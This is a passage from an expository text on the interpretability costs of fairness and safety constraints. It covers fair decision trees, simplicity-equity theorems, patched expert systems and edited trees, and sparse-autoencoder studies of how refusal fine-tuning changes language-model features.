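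To compare these trees with other kinds of model, the researchers define decision complexity as the minimum number of parameters a trained model needs to predict a new case. They count all nodes for a tree, features for logistic regression, and connections for a neural network. They also rate each kind of model for simulatability. The German data set is a small one about credit.

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German | Simulatability |
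|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | high |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 | medium to high |
| Tree from a standard learner | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | medium |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | low |

Decision complexity distinguishes small models from very large ones, but it is less reliable in between. On COMPAS and Adult, the neural network has a lower decision complexity than the standard tree, although Jo and colleagues rate the tree as easier to simulate. This happens because the measure counts all parameters equally. Classifying a case with a tree of depth 3 involves at most four of its 15 nodes, whereas a prediction from the network uses every connection. Decision complexity is defined as the minimum number of parameters needed for a prediction, but a tree's node count is much higher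 than that.

At the same level of unfairness, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new data than the small tree. Jo and colleagues call this gap the price of interpretability. It measures the accuracy lost by keeping a fair model small, but it doesn't measure how much larger a tree would have to be to satisfy the constraint without losing accuracy.

The average also covers only the levels of unfairness that both kinds of model reached. On COMPAS, the small trees had gaps from zero to about 30 points, and no other method covered that whole range. For gaps close to zero, there was often no complex model to compare with. The difficulty of the optimisation may also explain part of the 4.2 points. The solver did not finish the depth-3 trees within three hours, and the researchers trained their Adult trees on only 2,700 of about 30,000 records.

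### How simplicity can reduce both equity and efficiency

The experiments measure how a fairness constraint affects size or accuracy, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study how a model's simplicity affects fairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, they prove that, under certain assumptions, for every simple model there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more efficient.

In their setting, an institution ranks applicants and admits the highest-ranked until it fills its places. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Each applicant's true value to the institution depends on their features but not on their group. Efficiency is the average true value of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

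A model is simple if it sorts applicants into categories defined by the values of some features, ignoring the others, as the leaves of a small tree do, and if at least one category contains applicants with different true values. Each applicant's score is the average true value in their category.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose it has 50 places and 100 applicants with good grades. In the advantaged group, 60 applicants wrote strong essays and 20 wrote weak ones. In the disadvantaged group, 10 wrote strong essays and 10 wrote weak ones. Applicants with strong essays have a true value of 9, and those with weak essays have a true value of 5. The college draws lots within each category.

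| Rule for filling the 50 places | Average value | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 7.80 | 20% |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then grades only | 7.93 | 29% |
| Grades and group | 8.00 | 0% |
| Grades and essays | 9.00 | 14% |

The second rule improves on the first in both respects. It takes ten disadvantaged applicants who are better than their category's average and admits them before the others. Most of the proof shows that some step of this kind is always possible. Sometimes the step instead moves weak applicants from the advantaged group to a lower category, or moves only a fraction of the people with certain features.

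The last row shows that extra detail does not always help. Reading everyone's essay gives the highest average value but a lower share of disadvantaged applicants than the simple rule. The theorem guarantees only that some more complex rule is better in both respects, and in this example that rule treats applicants with equally strong essays differently according to their group. The law forbids this for some characteristics. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions often consider other forms of disadvantage, such as where an applicant lives, and that lawmakers need to know what is lost under a ban.

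In their other main result, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simplification that ignores group membership creates an incentive to discriminate. The third row shows an example. An applicant's group adds no information when the college reads essays, but it helps predict the quality of an essay the college hasn't read. Among applicants with good grades, advantaged ones have an average value of 8 and disadvantaged ones an average of 7, so a college that ignores essays and cares only about efficiency has a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this result with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' responses to job applications widened after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

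In very small models, group membership can even replace a relevant feature. Suppose applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three advantages. Each advantage is present in 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, independently of the other advantages. The groups are equally large, and half of all applicants can be admitted. If a decision tree has a single test and it is on one of the advantages, 91 per cent of the people it admits are qualified. If the test is on group membership, the figure is 97 per cent, although membership has no effect on whether anyone is qualified.

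### Assumptions and replies

The proof needs a strong form of disadvantage. Let A(*x*) and D(*x*) be the numbers of applicants with features *x* in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and *f*(*x*) their true value. The condition is that

*f*(*x*) > *f*(*x′*) implies A(*x*) / D(*x*) > A(*x′*) / D(*x′*).

The disadvantaged group must therefore make up a smaller share at each higher level of value. In the college example, the ratio is 6 to 1 for strong essays and 2 to 1 for weak ones. A lower average in the disadvantaged group is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which that group has the lower average but supplies most of the very best applicants, and no other rule can beat a particular simple rule on both counts.

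The proof also assumes that every combination of features occurs in both groups, and that no two different sets of applicants happen to have the same average value. The scores in the theorem are true averages, but a learner has to estimate them from data, and the estimates become less reliable as the categories get smaller. A more complex model may therefore not achieve the improvement that is possible in theory.

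Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* removes the disadvantage condition and replaces the measure of equity. Under the original measure, a model that admits only disadvantaged applicants counts as the fairest, and a perfectly accurate model may count as unfair. Agarwal's measure adds up the model's errors, weighting those that hurt the disadvantaged group at least as heavily as those that hurt the advantaged group. A more complex model can again improve on any simple one in both fairness and accuracy. But if all errors have the same weight, fairness is the same as accuracy, and the result means only that a more detailed model can be more accurate.

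Neither theorem establishes how large the improvement is or how much complexity it takes. Agarwal's proof moves an arbitrarily small share of applicants, so the gain may be tiny. The added complexity can also be small. In the college example, a rule list needs only one more rule, placed at the top, for disadvantaged applicants with good grades and strong essays. The 4.2 points that Jo and colleagues measured are a better guide to what small models lose in practice, at least on their three data sets.

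Neither proof covers linear models, such as logistic regression, because they add up weighted features instead of sorting people into categories. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether a similar result holds for linear models.

The theorems also don't account for what people can learn by reading a model, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that simple rules may be easier to audit. Lawless and colleagues give an example using COMPAS data. A limit on equalised odds reduced the gap in missed reoffenders between Black and white defendants from 20 percentage points to 1, and the gap in false alarms from 22 points to 3.4, while accuracy fell from 67.2 to 65.1 per cent. But reading the rules shows that, with or without the limit, they never predict that a Black woman will reoffend. This is hard to see in the averages by race, because Black women who reoffended make up only 3 per cent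 of the data. The researchers suggest defining four groups by race and gender and limiting the gap between each pair, which requires six comparisons instead of one.

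## Patches added to rule bases and finished models

The fairness methods above build the requirement into the search for a model. Often, though, a model is already in use when someone notices a problem, and changing part of it is quicker than training a new one. How much complexity a patch adds depends on the form of the model and where the patch goes.

### What one override costs

A hospital might use a decision tree for pneumonia patients with seven tests and eight leaves, or 15 nodes in all. Two leaves predict high risk and six predict low risk. The hospital then decides that every patient with asthma must count as high risk.

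The simplest patch puts an asthma test in front of the tree. Patients with asthma go to a new "high risk" leaf, and everyone else goes through the old tree. This adds two nodes. The hospital could instead leave the top of the tree unchanged and replace each of the six "low risk" leaves with an asthma test that has two leaves, which adds 12 nodes.

Now suppose the override applies only to patients with both asthma and low oxygen. Patients without asthma still need the old tree, and so do asthma patients with normal oxygen. Branches cannot rejoin, so the new tree has to contain the old one twice.

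| Override | Nodes |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| One condition, in front | 17 |
| One condition, at six leaves | 27 |
| Two joint conditions, in front | 33 |
| Two joint conditions, at six leaves | 39 |

In general, putting an override with *k* joint conditions in front of a tree with *N* nodes produces a tree with *k*(*N* + 1) + 1 nodes. Some nodes can sometimes be removed. For example, if the old tree already tests oxygen, the copy for patients with normal oxygen can drop that test. Without such savings, adding three overrides with two conditions each, one after another, increases the tree from 15 nodes to 33, then 69, then 141.

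In a rule list, either override takes one line at the top, because "otherwise" covers every case where a rule does not apply. But every later rule then holds only where the new one does not. An old line that gives patients under 40 a low risk no longer does so for a 30-year-old with asthma, even though its wording has not changed. After ten such patches, the list is only ten lines longer, but a reader has to rule out ten exceptions before reaching the first original rule.

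### Two expert systems that kept changing

Long experience with patched rules comes from expert systems, programs that apply rules written by subject experts. One of them, GARVAN-ES1, added comments to thyroid test results to help general practitioners interpret them. According to Richards's *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. It produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and was difficult to maintain.

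Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to the way experts explain themselves. Experts justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. A doctor comparing two patients might point to one high reading and take everything else about them for granted. A rule that applies whenever that reading is high also covers patients the doctor never had in mind, so someone has to add conditions to exclude them.

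XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer systems, was about ten times as large. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The system still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and the company developed a new rule language for its successor. Wright (1993) likewise considers keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

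These complaints are about changing the rules rather than following any one of them. But to change a rule safely, a maintainer has to know which other rules it affects, and in a large rule base finding out may require reading far more than the rule itself. Gaines and Compton point out that the rules of an ordinary expert system look like separate modules, but changing one can affect others. A small edit can have large consequences through a series of other rules.

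People wrote these rules, and XCON's maintainers changed theirs largely because the products changed. We therefore can't use the rule counts to estimate how much a safety constraint adds to a learned model. A learner can also replace all its rules in one training run, which XCON's maintainers could not do. But an override changes the meaning of the rules below it whether a person or an algorithm wrote the rules.

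### Corrections as local exceptions

Compton and Jansen responded with ripple-down rules, which attach each correction to the rule that made the mistake. Each rule can have two links. The program follows the "if true" link to look for exceptions when the rule applies, and the "if false" link to an alternative when it doesn't. The last rule that applied gives the answer.

Gaines and Compton show this with rules from a rebuilt version of GARVAN-ES1. One rule gives diagnosis 32 when two thyroid hormone readings are low. An exception changes the diagnosis to 11 if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. A new patient matched both the rule and the exception, but the correct diagnosis was 15. The expert compared this patient with the only earlier patient given diagnosis 11 by that exception. One difference was that the new patient was recorded as sick, so the expert added an exception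 to the exception, which gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick.

The new rule can affect only patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from that one rule, so the expert doesn't have to consider any others. The rule for diagnosis 11 is itself an exception to the rule for diagnosis 32, so if the expert had edited it directly, they would also have had to check the patients who fell under the rule for diagnosis 32.

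The correction is written with a single condition, but to understand when it applies, a reader has to follow the links back and collect the others: both hormone readings are low, TSH is high and the patient is sick. The full rule has four conditions, and a rule in a longer chain would have more. Counting only the conditions written in each rule therefore understates how much someone has to read. A short rule list similarly looks simpler than it is, because each line depends on the exceptions that come before it.

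The rebuilt system had about 550 rules instead of 650, and Gaines and Compton describe them as simpler. People could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. Some of the improvement may have come from building the system a second time, since work on the earlier version had already settled many of the questions. Still, the rebuild shows that a collection of local exceptions doesn't have to be larger than the rule base it replaces.

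*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) draws on several years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells software of this kind. Experts kept adding rules for years, and they could do so very quickly however large or old the rule base was. The method makes writing rules easy by sparing experts from reading the rest, so their speed doesn't show that anyone could read the whole rule base after those years.

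One reason to doubt it is that, in the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or changes a rule. Richards shows with a small example how this creates redundancy. Five rules identify a frog, a toad, a leopard, a panther and a tiger. If the user later wants the program to name the type of animal as well, such as mammal or amphibian, each of the five rules needs an exception with a combined answer, which makes ten rules. A version of the method that can give several answers at once needs eight. If the user had wanted both answers from the start, the original version would have needed five rules and the newer one six.

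The order of the cases matters too. In the newer version, the expert first sees a leopard and writes a rule that anything with black spots is a leopard. Then a toad with black spots arrives, and the expert adds an exception for animals with short back legs. The program now defines a leopard as an animal with black spots and without short back legs. If the toad had come first, the exception would have been unnecessary. The definition is right for every animal seen so far, but it reflects the history of the corrections more than anything about leopards. Richards doesn't measure how common such exceptions are in real systems.

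Algorithms can learn the same structure from data. Gaines and Compton describe one that adds conditions to a rule only while a statistical test suggests the improvement is not due to chance. It can stop early and leave a general rule with many exceptions, or continue and produce a specific rule with few. The choice need not affect accuracy, and they compare it to a difference in cognitive style between human experts. The same safety behaviour could therefore appear as a short rule with a visible exception or as several longer rules with no exception.

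### Editing a finished tree

A patch can change a decision tree without adding to it. Kanamori and Arimura (2019), in *Fairness-aware Edit of Thresholds in a Learned Decision Tree*, make a finished tree fairer by changing only the numbers in its tests, such as the income above which an applicant goes to the right-hand branch. The tests stay in the same places and use the same features.

A repair can also keep a tree's tests and change the predictions in its leaves, as the repairs that restored monotonicity to the lender's tree did. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) presents FairRepair, a tool that does this for group fairness. The user sets a minimum ratio between the groups' approval rates. The tool calculates the smallest share of people whose outcomes would have to change to meet this requirement. A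 solver then looks for leaves to flip that meet it without changing many more outcomes than that. If flipping whole leaves isn't enough, the tool splits some of them.

In the single trees that Zhang and colleagues tested, the solver never had to split a leaf in this way, so they report no growth. But the tool begins by dividing every path through the tree by protected group, such as men and women. If the 15-node tree above doesn't test for sex, its eight leaves become 16 paths. A single tree that tests for sex first and then has a copy of the original for each group could have 31 nodes. It could also treat a man and a woman differently when they are otherwise alike.

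The results on the Adult census data suggest that this happened. Before the repair, the trees predicted a high income for 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women. With the minimum ratio set at 0.95, the figures were 30.9 and 29.3 per cent. Almost all of the change therefore fell on women, which is easiest to achieve by flipping only the women's half of a path. Accuracy fell from 96.3 to 90.5 per cent. (The starting figure is far above the 83 per cent of the unconstrained rule list for the same data, so it probably includes cases from training.)

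These trees were already too large to read before the repair, with up to about 5,500 paths. In random forests, the repair did add paths, but fewer than 1,400 per tree, compared with an average of about 30,000 already there. With a minimum ratio of 0.8 and groups defined by sex and race, the repair changed between 5 and 10 per cent of a forest's predictions, depending on how close to the theoretical minimum the user asked it to stay.

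Kanamori (2022), in *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization*, works with trees small enough to read and examines how much of the original tree remains after editing. His method can delete nodes, replace the feature in a test or change the prediction in a leaf, but it cannot insert anything, so the tree never grows. The user chooses whether to minimise the number of edits or the share of people whose prediction changes.

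In one example, a seven-node tree for credit decisions was unfair to people under 25, who were missing from its training data. Retraining it under a fairness constraint changed four of the seven nodes and 26 per cent of the predictions. Editing the original tree instead changed one node, raising its cutoff for loan length from ten months to 24, and altered 15 per cent of the predictions. Both methods reduced the parity gap from about 15 percentage points to roughly 2 or less, with almost no change in accuracy.

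Kanamori then repeated the experiment with trees up to four tests deep. He again trained the original trees on only one group, which often made them unfair, and used ten splits of each data set. The error and parity gap below are for new cases.

| Data and method | Edits | Predictions changed | Error | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, retrained | 16.2 | 25.1% | 29.5% | 8.2 |
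| German credit, fewest changed predictions | 4.9 | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.5 |
| German credit, fewest edits | 1.0 | 17.2% | 29.8% | 6.6 |
| COMPAS, retrained | 15.1 | 32.5% | 39.9% | 7.9 |
| COMPAS, fewest changed predictions | 8.2 | 20.4% | 40.1% | 9.5 |
| COMPAS, fewest edits | 1.7 | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 |

A tree that looks almost the same can behave quite differently. On the German data, a single edit changed 17 per cent of the predictions, while about five edits, chosen to alter as few predictions as possible, changed only 9 per cent. A reader who knows the old tree would prefer the single edit, but it would affect more customers. The 9 per cent might be lower with more computing time, because the solver did not finish that version of the problem within its five-hour limit.

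The German results also show that a fairness constraint on the training data may guarantee little about new cases. The constraint limited the gap to 1 point, and all three methods were well within that limit on average during training, but on new cases the gap was between 6.6 and 9.5 points.

Some of the replacement tests are hard to justify, like the working-hours rule in the FairCORELS list. On COMPAS, one edit replaced a test for at most one earlier offence with a test of whether the current charge was a felony, and another replaced a test for at most three earlier offences with one for juvenile misdemeanours. Neither edit makes the tree longer, but someone who sees only the edited tree might wonder why the branch with the juvenile test does not consider adult offences. The reason is the fairness limit, which the tree does not show.

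### Rules laid over a classifier

When a model is too complex to edit, its users can write rules to apply on top of it. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) calls its version a "patch". Because the patch leaves the model unchanged, it is a guardrail in the sense used here, like a shield for a policy.

Suppose a bank used to approve applicants over 30 who had a master's degree and an income above $50,000, and it trained a classifier on those decisions. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26. The system shows the user a rule that approximates the classifier's behaviour, and the user changes 30 to 26. When a 28-year-old with the right degree and income applies, the classifier rejects the application. The system finds the user's rule and reruns the classifier with the applicant's age set to 31. If the classifier approves, age was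 the obstacle, and the system approves the loan. If the classifier still rejects the application, perhaps because of a bad credit record, the rejection stands.

Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint, which they recommend for legal requirements, would approve the applicant regardless of the classifier's second answer. The hard version is simpler for a reader because the rule alone determines what happens to anyone it covers. Under the soft version, the reader has to know the rule, work out the altered age and then predict the output of a classifier that may be impossible to follow by hand. The soft version keeps more of the original model's behavior but is therefore harder to simulate.

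Daly and colleagues tested both versions with logistic regression on four standard data sets. Simulated users supplied corrections from a rule set learned on all the data, including the test cases, so real users would probably gain less. When the classifier was trained on at least a fifth of the data, the soft version was usually more accurate. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, because simple rules decide who has won. When the classifier was trained on only 2 per cent of the data and never retrained, the hard version did better, because the soft one still depended on a poor model.

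Overlays can accumulate rules just as expert systems can. Two users' rules may give opposite answers for the same applicant, and Daly and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no rules conflict. After retraining, the classifier may no longer behave as the old explanation described, but the system still has to check every stored correction. The researchers suggest that once training has caught up with a new policy, its rule could move from the overlay into training as a constraint. This would at least keep the overlay from growing indefinitely.

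### Redrawing a curve

In the additive models that Caruana and colleagues favour, a patch can make the model simpler, because an expert who distrusts a bump in a feature's curve can flatten it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists make such edits. They can draw a straight line between two points, level a section, remove a feature's effect or force part of a curve to rise. The program forces the rise with isotonic regression, the same method used to repair the monotone trees.

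A doctor on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The risk curve had a peak at a body temperature of 96°F with no physiological explanation, and a dip between 103 and 104°F that might have made very ill children look healthier. The doctor removed both, along with several smaller dips at higher temperatures. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the doctor said. The edits left the curve with fewer bends to explain and added no parts to the model.

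For breathing rates above normal, the doctor made the curve rise but kept its plateau, which reflects children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast without having sepsis. A straight line would have been the simplest edit, but it would have erased the plateau.

The team also edited the pneumonia model from the first section. Its age curve dropped sharply after 100, as if these patients were 30 years younger, so the team raised that part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and caused two new errors, both false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, too little to notice without looking at the affected group. Women were overrepresented in that group because they live longer.

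For asthma, the team removed the feature's effect on the score and left the other curves unchanged. Retraining the model without the asthma feature might instead have shifted part of the pattern to features that go along with asthma, as happened with findings A and B in the imaginary pneumonia group.

A reader of the edited graph can't tell which parts come from data and which from a doctor's decision. GAM Changer therefore records each edit and the reason for it, and lets users undo any of them. The edited graph is easier to read than the original, but readers also need the edit history to learn why the curve is flat after 100.

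Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists use the program to edit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. All seven had seen implausible patterns in their own work. Some had to remove them because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, so for these lenders the patch is part of making the model explainable. But one participant thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that people could add whatever relationship they wanted.

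They also disagreed about what to fix. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since someone without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway, one because other features already covered experience and the other because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the lower scores but smoothed out small bumps in the curve, which they attributed to overfitting, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

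## Safety fine-tuning and the features inside a language model

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished network further on a narrower set of examples, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals. They can't see exactly what this changed, as a doctor can after flattening one curve in an additive model, because fine-tuning can slightly adjust every weight in the network, and a list of a billion small adjustments doesn't explain the change. The number of units and weights stays the same, so counting them can't show whether safety training has made the model harder to read. To find that out, researchers have to compare the network's internal activity before and after the training.

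### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, the activity *h*. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, this list has 1,152 numbers. Few of them seem to mean much alone. A common explanation is that the model spreads each concept over many numbers, which lets it represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list.

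A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity by a weighted sum of the features in its dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, the *z* in front of it is the feature's strength on this token, and *b* is a constant. An encoder calculates the strengths from *h* and sets any below a threshold to zero. A dictionary for Gemma can have 262,144 features, but on any one token nearly all have a strength of zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that the sum matches *h* as closely as possible while keeping few features active. Some versions penalise the total strength, and others allow a fixed number of features, such as 100 per token.

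People or language models then look at the texts where a feature is strongest and write a short description of it, such as "legal disclaimers". Someone studying the network can read a short list of described features for each token instead of 1,152 numbers.

The dictionary describes the activity of one network at one point in its training. Fine-tuning may add directions that the dictionary lacks, or move a feature's strength from just above the threshold to just below it. The dictionary does not reflect these changes unless someone retrains it.

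To measure such changes, researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity of the raw activity before and after fine-tuning can differ widely from that of the features. For example, a tiny network's activity might consist of three numbers. The first is always 10, so the dictionary includes it in the constant, and the other two each have their own feature. Before fine-tuning, the activity on some token is (10, 2, 0), and afterwards it is (10, 0, 2). The cosine similarity of the activity is 100/104, or about 0.96. The feature strengths go from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so their similarity is zero, even though the dictionary reconstructs the activity perfectly both times.

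### Four kinds of fine-tuning on one model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, made this comparison on Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on refusing harmful requests, arithmetic problems, inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool use had only 50. Chopra then applied Google's published dictionaries for the original model to each copy, without retraining them, and compared activity before and after fine-tuning on held-out texts from the same task. The table shows an early, a middle and a late layer of the model's 26.

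| Fine-tuning task | Raw activity, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Arithmetic | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Tool use (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Chopra mainly argues that the raw activity hardly seems to change while the features change a lot. The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.980 still differ by a fifth of that length, which leaves room for real changes in the raw activity.

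By this measure, safety tuning was not unusually disruptive. In the late layer, it disturbed the features as much as arithmetic tuning and much less than inference tuning, and it changed the raw activity least of all. Most of the change came from the first 400 refusal examples, which lowered the similarity of the late-layer features to 0.762. The other 1,600 examples lowered it only to 0.707.

The comparison between tasks is rough because Chopra trained one copy of the model per task and tested each on different texts. Google had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so the model may have refused many harmful requests before the experiment. If so, the experiment measured the effect of further safety training, and initial safety training might change the features more. The results might also differ for a model with far more than a billion weights.

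### Does safety tuning disrupt earlier layers?

Chopra also concludes that safety tuning, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts features in earlier layers. Chopra bases this on counts of disrupted features at layers 7 and 22, which were 30 and 10 for safety tuning, 10 and 20 for arithmetic, 10 and 10 for inference, and 10 and 50 for tool use.

To get these counts, Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activity and kept enough of them to account for 90 per cent of the variation, up to a maximum of 50. Chopra then shifted the original activity along each direction and counted how many features switched on or off. A direction was an outlier if its count was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For each outlier, Chopra looked up the ten features that switched most often.

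The reported totals are therefore ten times the number of outlier directions. Safety tuning had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, but this doesn't mean it switched three times as many features at layer 7.

Those three directions may not be outliers. Three values can all lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average only if there are at least ten values. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89.3 per cent of the variation after safety tuning, so Chopra probably needed only one or two more to reach 90 per cent. When no direction passes the 1.5-standard-deviation test, the method takes the five with the highest counts. If there were only three directions, it would presumably have taken all three.

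The similarity figures don't support the conclusion either. At layer 7, the features changed slightly less after safety tuning than after tuning on arithmetic or inference. The results for safety and arithmetic are almost identical at layers 7 and 22, so if safety training has a special effect on early layers, cosine similarity doesn't detect it.

Chopra also had a language model sort the disrupted features into categories by their descriptions. After safety tuning, only two of the 30 features from layer 7 concerned safety, and none of the ten from layer 22 did. Of those ten, four concerned reasoning, three text structure, two computer code and one unrelated trivia. A reader could hardly tell from the descriptions that the model had been trained to refuse. But the result depends partly on the dictionary. With the smallest of Chopra's three dictionaries, four of the ten features at layer 22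 were trivia instead of one.

### A stale dictionary or a less readable network

A change in feature activity doesn't show that a network has become harder to read. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should respond to them differently inside, and a working tool ought to register the difference. Three situations could lie behind Chopra's figures:

- The old dictionary still reconstructs the activity well. The network uses the same features on different occasions, as in the three-number example.
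- The old dictionary reconstructs the activity badly, but a retrained one does well. The tool is stale, and the network is as readable as before.
- Even a retrained dictionary does worse than the original did, or people find its features harder to describe. The network has become less readable, at least with this kind of tool.

Cosine similarity cannot distinguish between them. Doing so requires measuring how well the old dictionary reconstructs the new activity and comparing that with how well a retrained dictionary does.

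Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made both measurements in *Feature Drift*, but for chat training as a whole, not safety training alone. They used six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model its developers fine-tuned from it. The researchers trained dictionaries on the base models with ordinary text and measured how much of the variation in activity the dictionaries failed to explain.

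Switching the base models from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share by about 5 per cent. Switching from the base models to the chat models then raised it by another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the increase therefore appeared before any fine-tuning, because the dictionaries had not been built for conversations. The Qwen dictionaries barely got worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models.

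Dictionaries trained afresh on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the old ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. This gain is slightly larger than the old dictionaries' loss, so a retrained dictionary seems to fit a chat model about as well as the original fitted the base model, although the two figures come from different kinds of text. This evidence suggests that the old dictionaries were somewhat outdated, and that chat training did not make the networks harder to reconstruct.

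The result agrees with earlier work on moving dictionaries between models. The title of one such study and Galichin and colleagues' summary of it both state that dictionaries trained on base models usually transfer to chat models, although Chopra cites the study as evidence that dictionaries are fragile after fine-tuning.

The deepest layers may be an exception. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. The researchers compared two dictionaries in the instruction-tuned version, one trained on the base model and one on the tuned model. At five of the six layers they tested, the model behaved almost the same with either dictionary, but at the deepest layer the results clearly differed. Chopra's features also changed most in the late layer, so a dictionary trained before fine-tuning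 is probably least reliable there.

### Old features with new meanings

Galichin and colleagues then tested whether old dictionaries work so well because fine-tuning barely changes the model's activity. They picked out the tokens on which the activity had changed a lot, meaning that the cosine similarity between the base and chat models' activity was below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the old dictionaries captured part of what was new in the chat model's activity, but with different features. The overlap, meaning the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 features are active in each model and the overlap is 0.25, the two models share only 40 of them.

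The researchers argue that fine-tuning mostly activates existing features in new contexts, which they call feature drift, rather than creating new features. In their account, refusal arises largely in this way.

Reconstruction scores don't measure whether feature descriptions remain accurate after drift. Each description is based on texts that activated the feature in the original model. Suppose a feature described as "apologies" also activates on requests for weapons after safety training. The dictionary still reconstructs the activity, but a reader who trusts the old description will misunderstand what the model is doing. Writing new descriptions from the tuned model's activity would help, and should take less computation than training a new dictionary. Neither Galichin and colleagues nor Chopra reports how many of the old descriptions are still accurate.

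Despite this risk, researchers sometimes keep an old dictionary on purpose. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with different alignment methods, and analyzes all of them with the base model's dictionary so that a given feature is the same direction in every model. The comparison therefore misses anything the base dictionary lacks.

Other researchers train dictionaries directly on tuned models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a set for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and shows that some of their features can push the models towards refusing. Instruction-tuned models therefore still contain usable features, but this doesn't establish whether those features are easier or harder to understand than those of the base models.

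### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids the choice between an old dictionary and a new one by learning a single dictionary for both models. For each token, it calculates one set of feature strengths from the activity of the base model and the chat model together. Every feature has two directions, *d*_base and *d*_chat, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two models' activity. If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base direction should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers measure this with

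Δ = ½ × (1 + (|*d*_chat| − |*d*_base|) / max(|*d*_chat|, |*d*_base|))

The value is 0.5 when both directions have the same length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Features with a value of at least 0.9 count as "chat-only", meaning their base direction is at most a fifth as long as their chat direction.

Early crosscoders found many chat-only features, relatively few of which were interpretable. This looked like evidence that chat training adds obscure features to a network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of it to the way researchers had trained the crosscoders. To keep few features active, the training penalised each feature by

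strength × (|*d*_base| + |*d*_chat|)

One of the two ways this penalty creates false chat-only features involves concepts that are present but weak in the base model. Shrinking such a concept's base direction to zero may reduce the penalty enough to outweigh the loss of accuracy. The concept then looks new, although fine-tuning only made it stronger.

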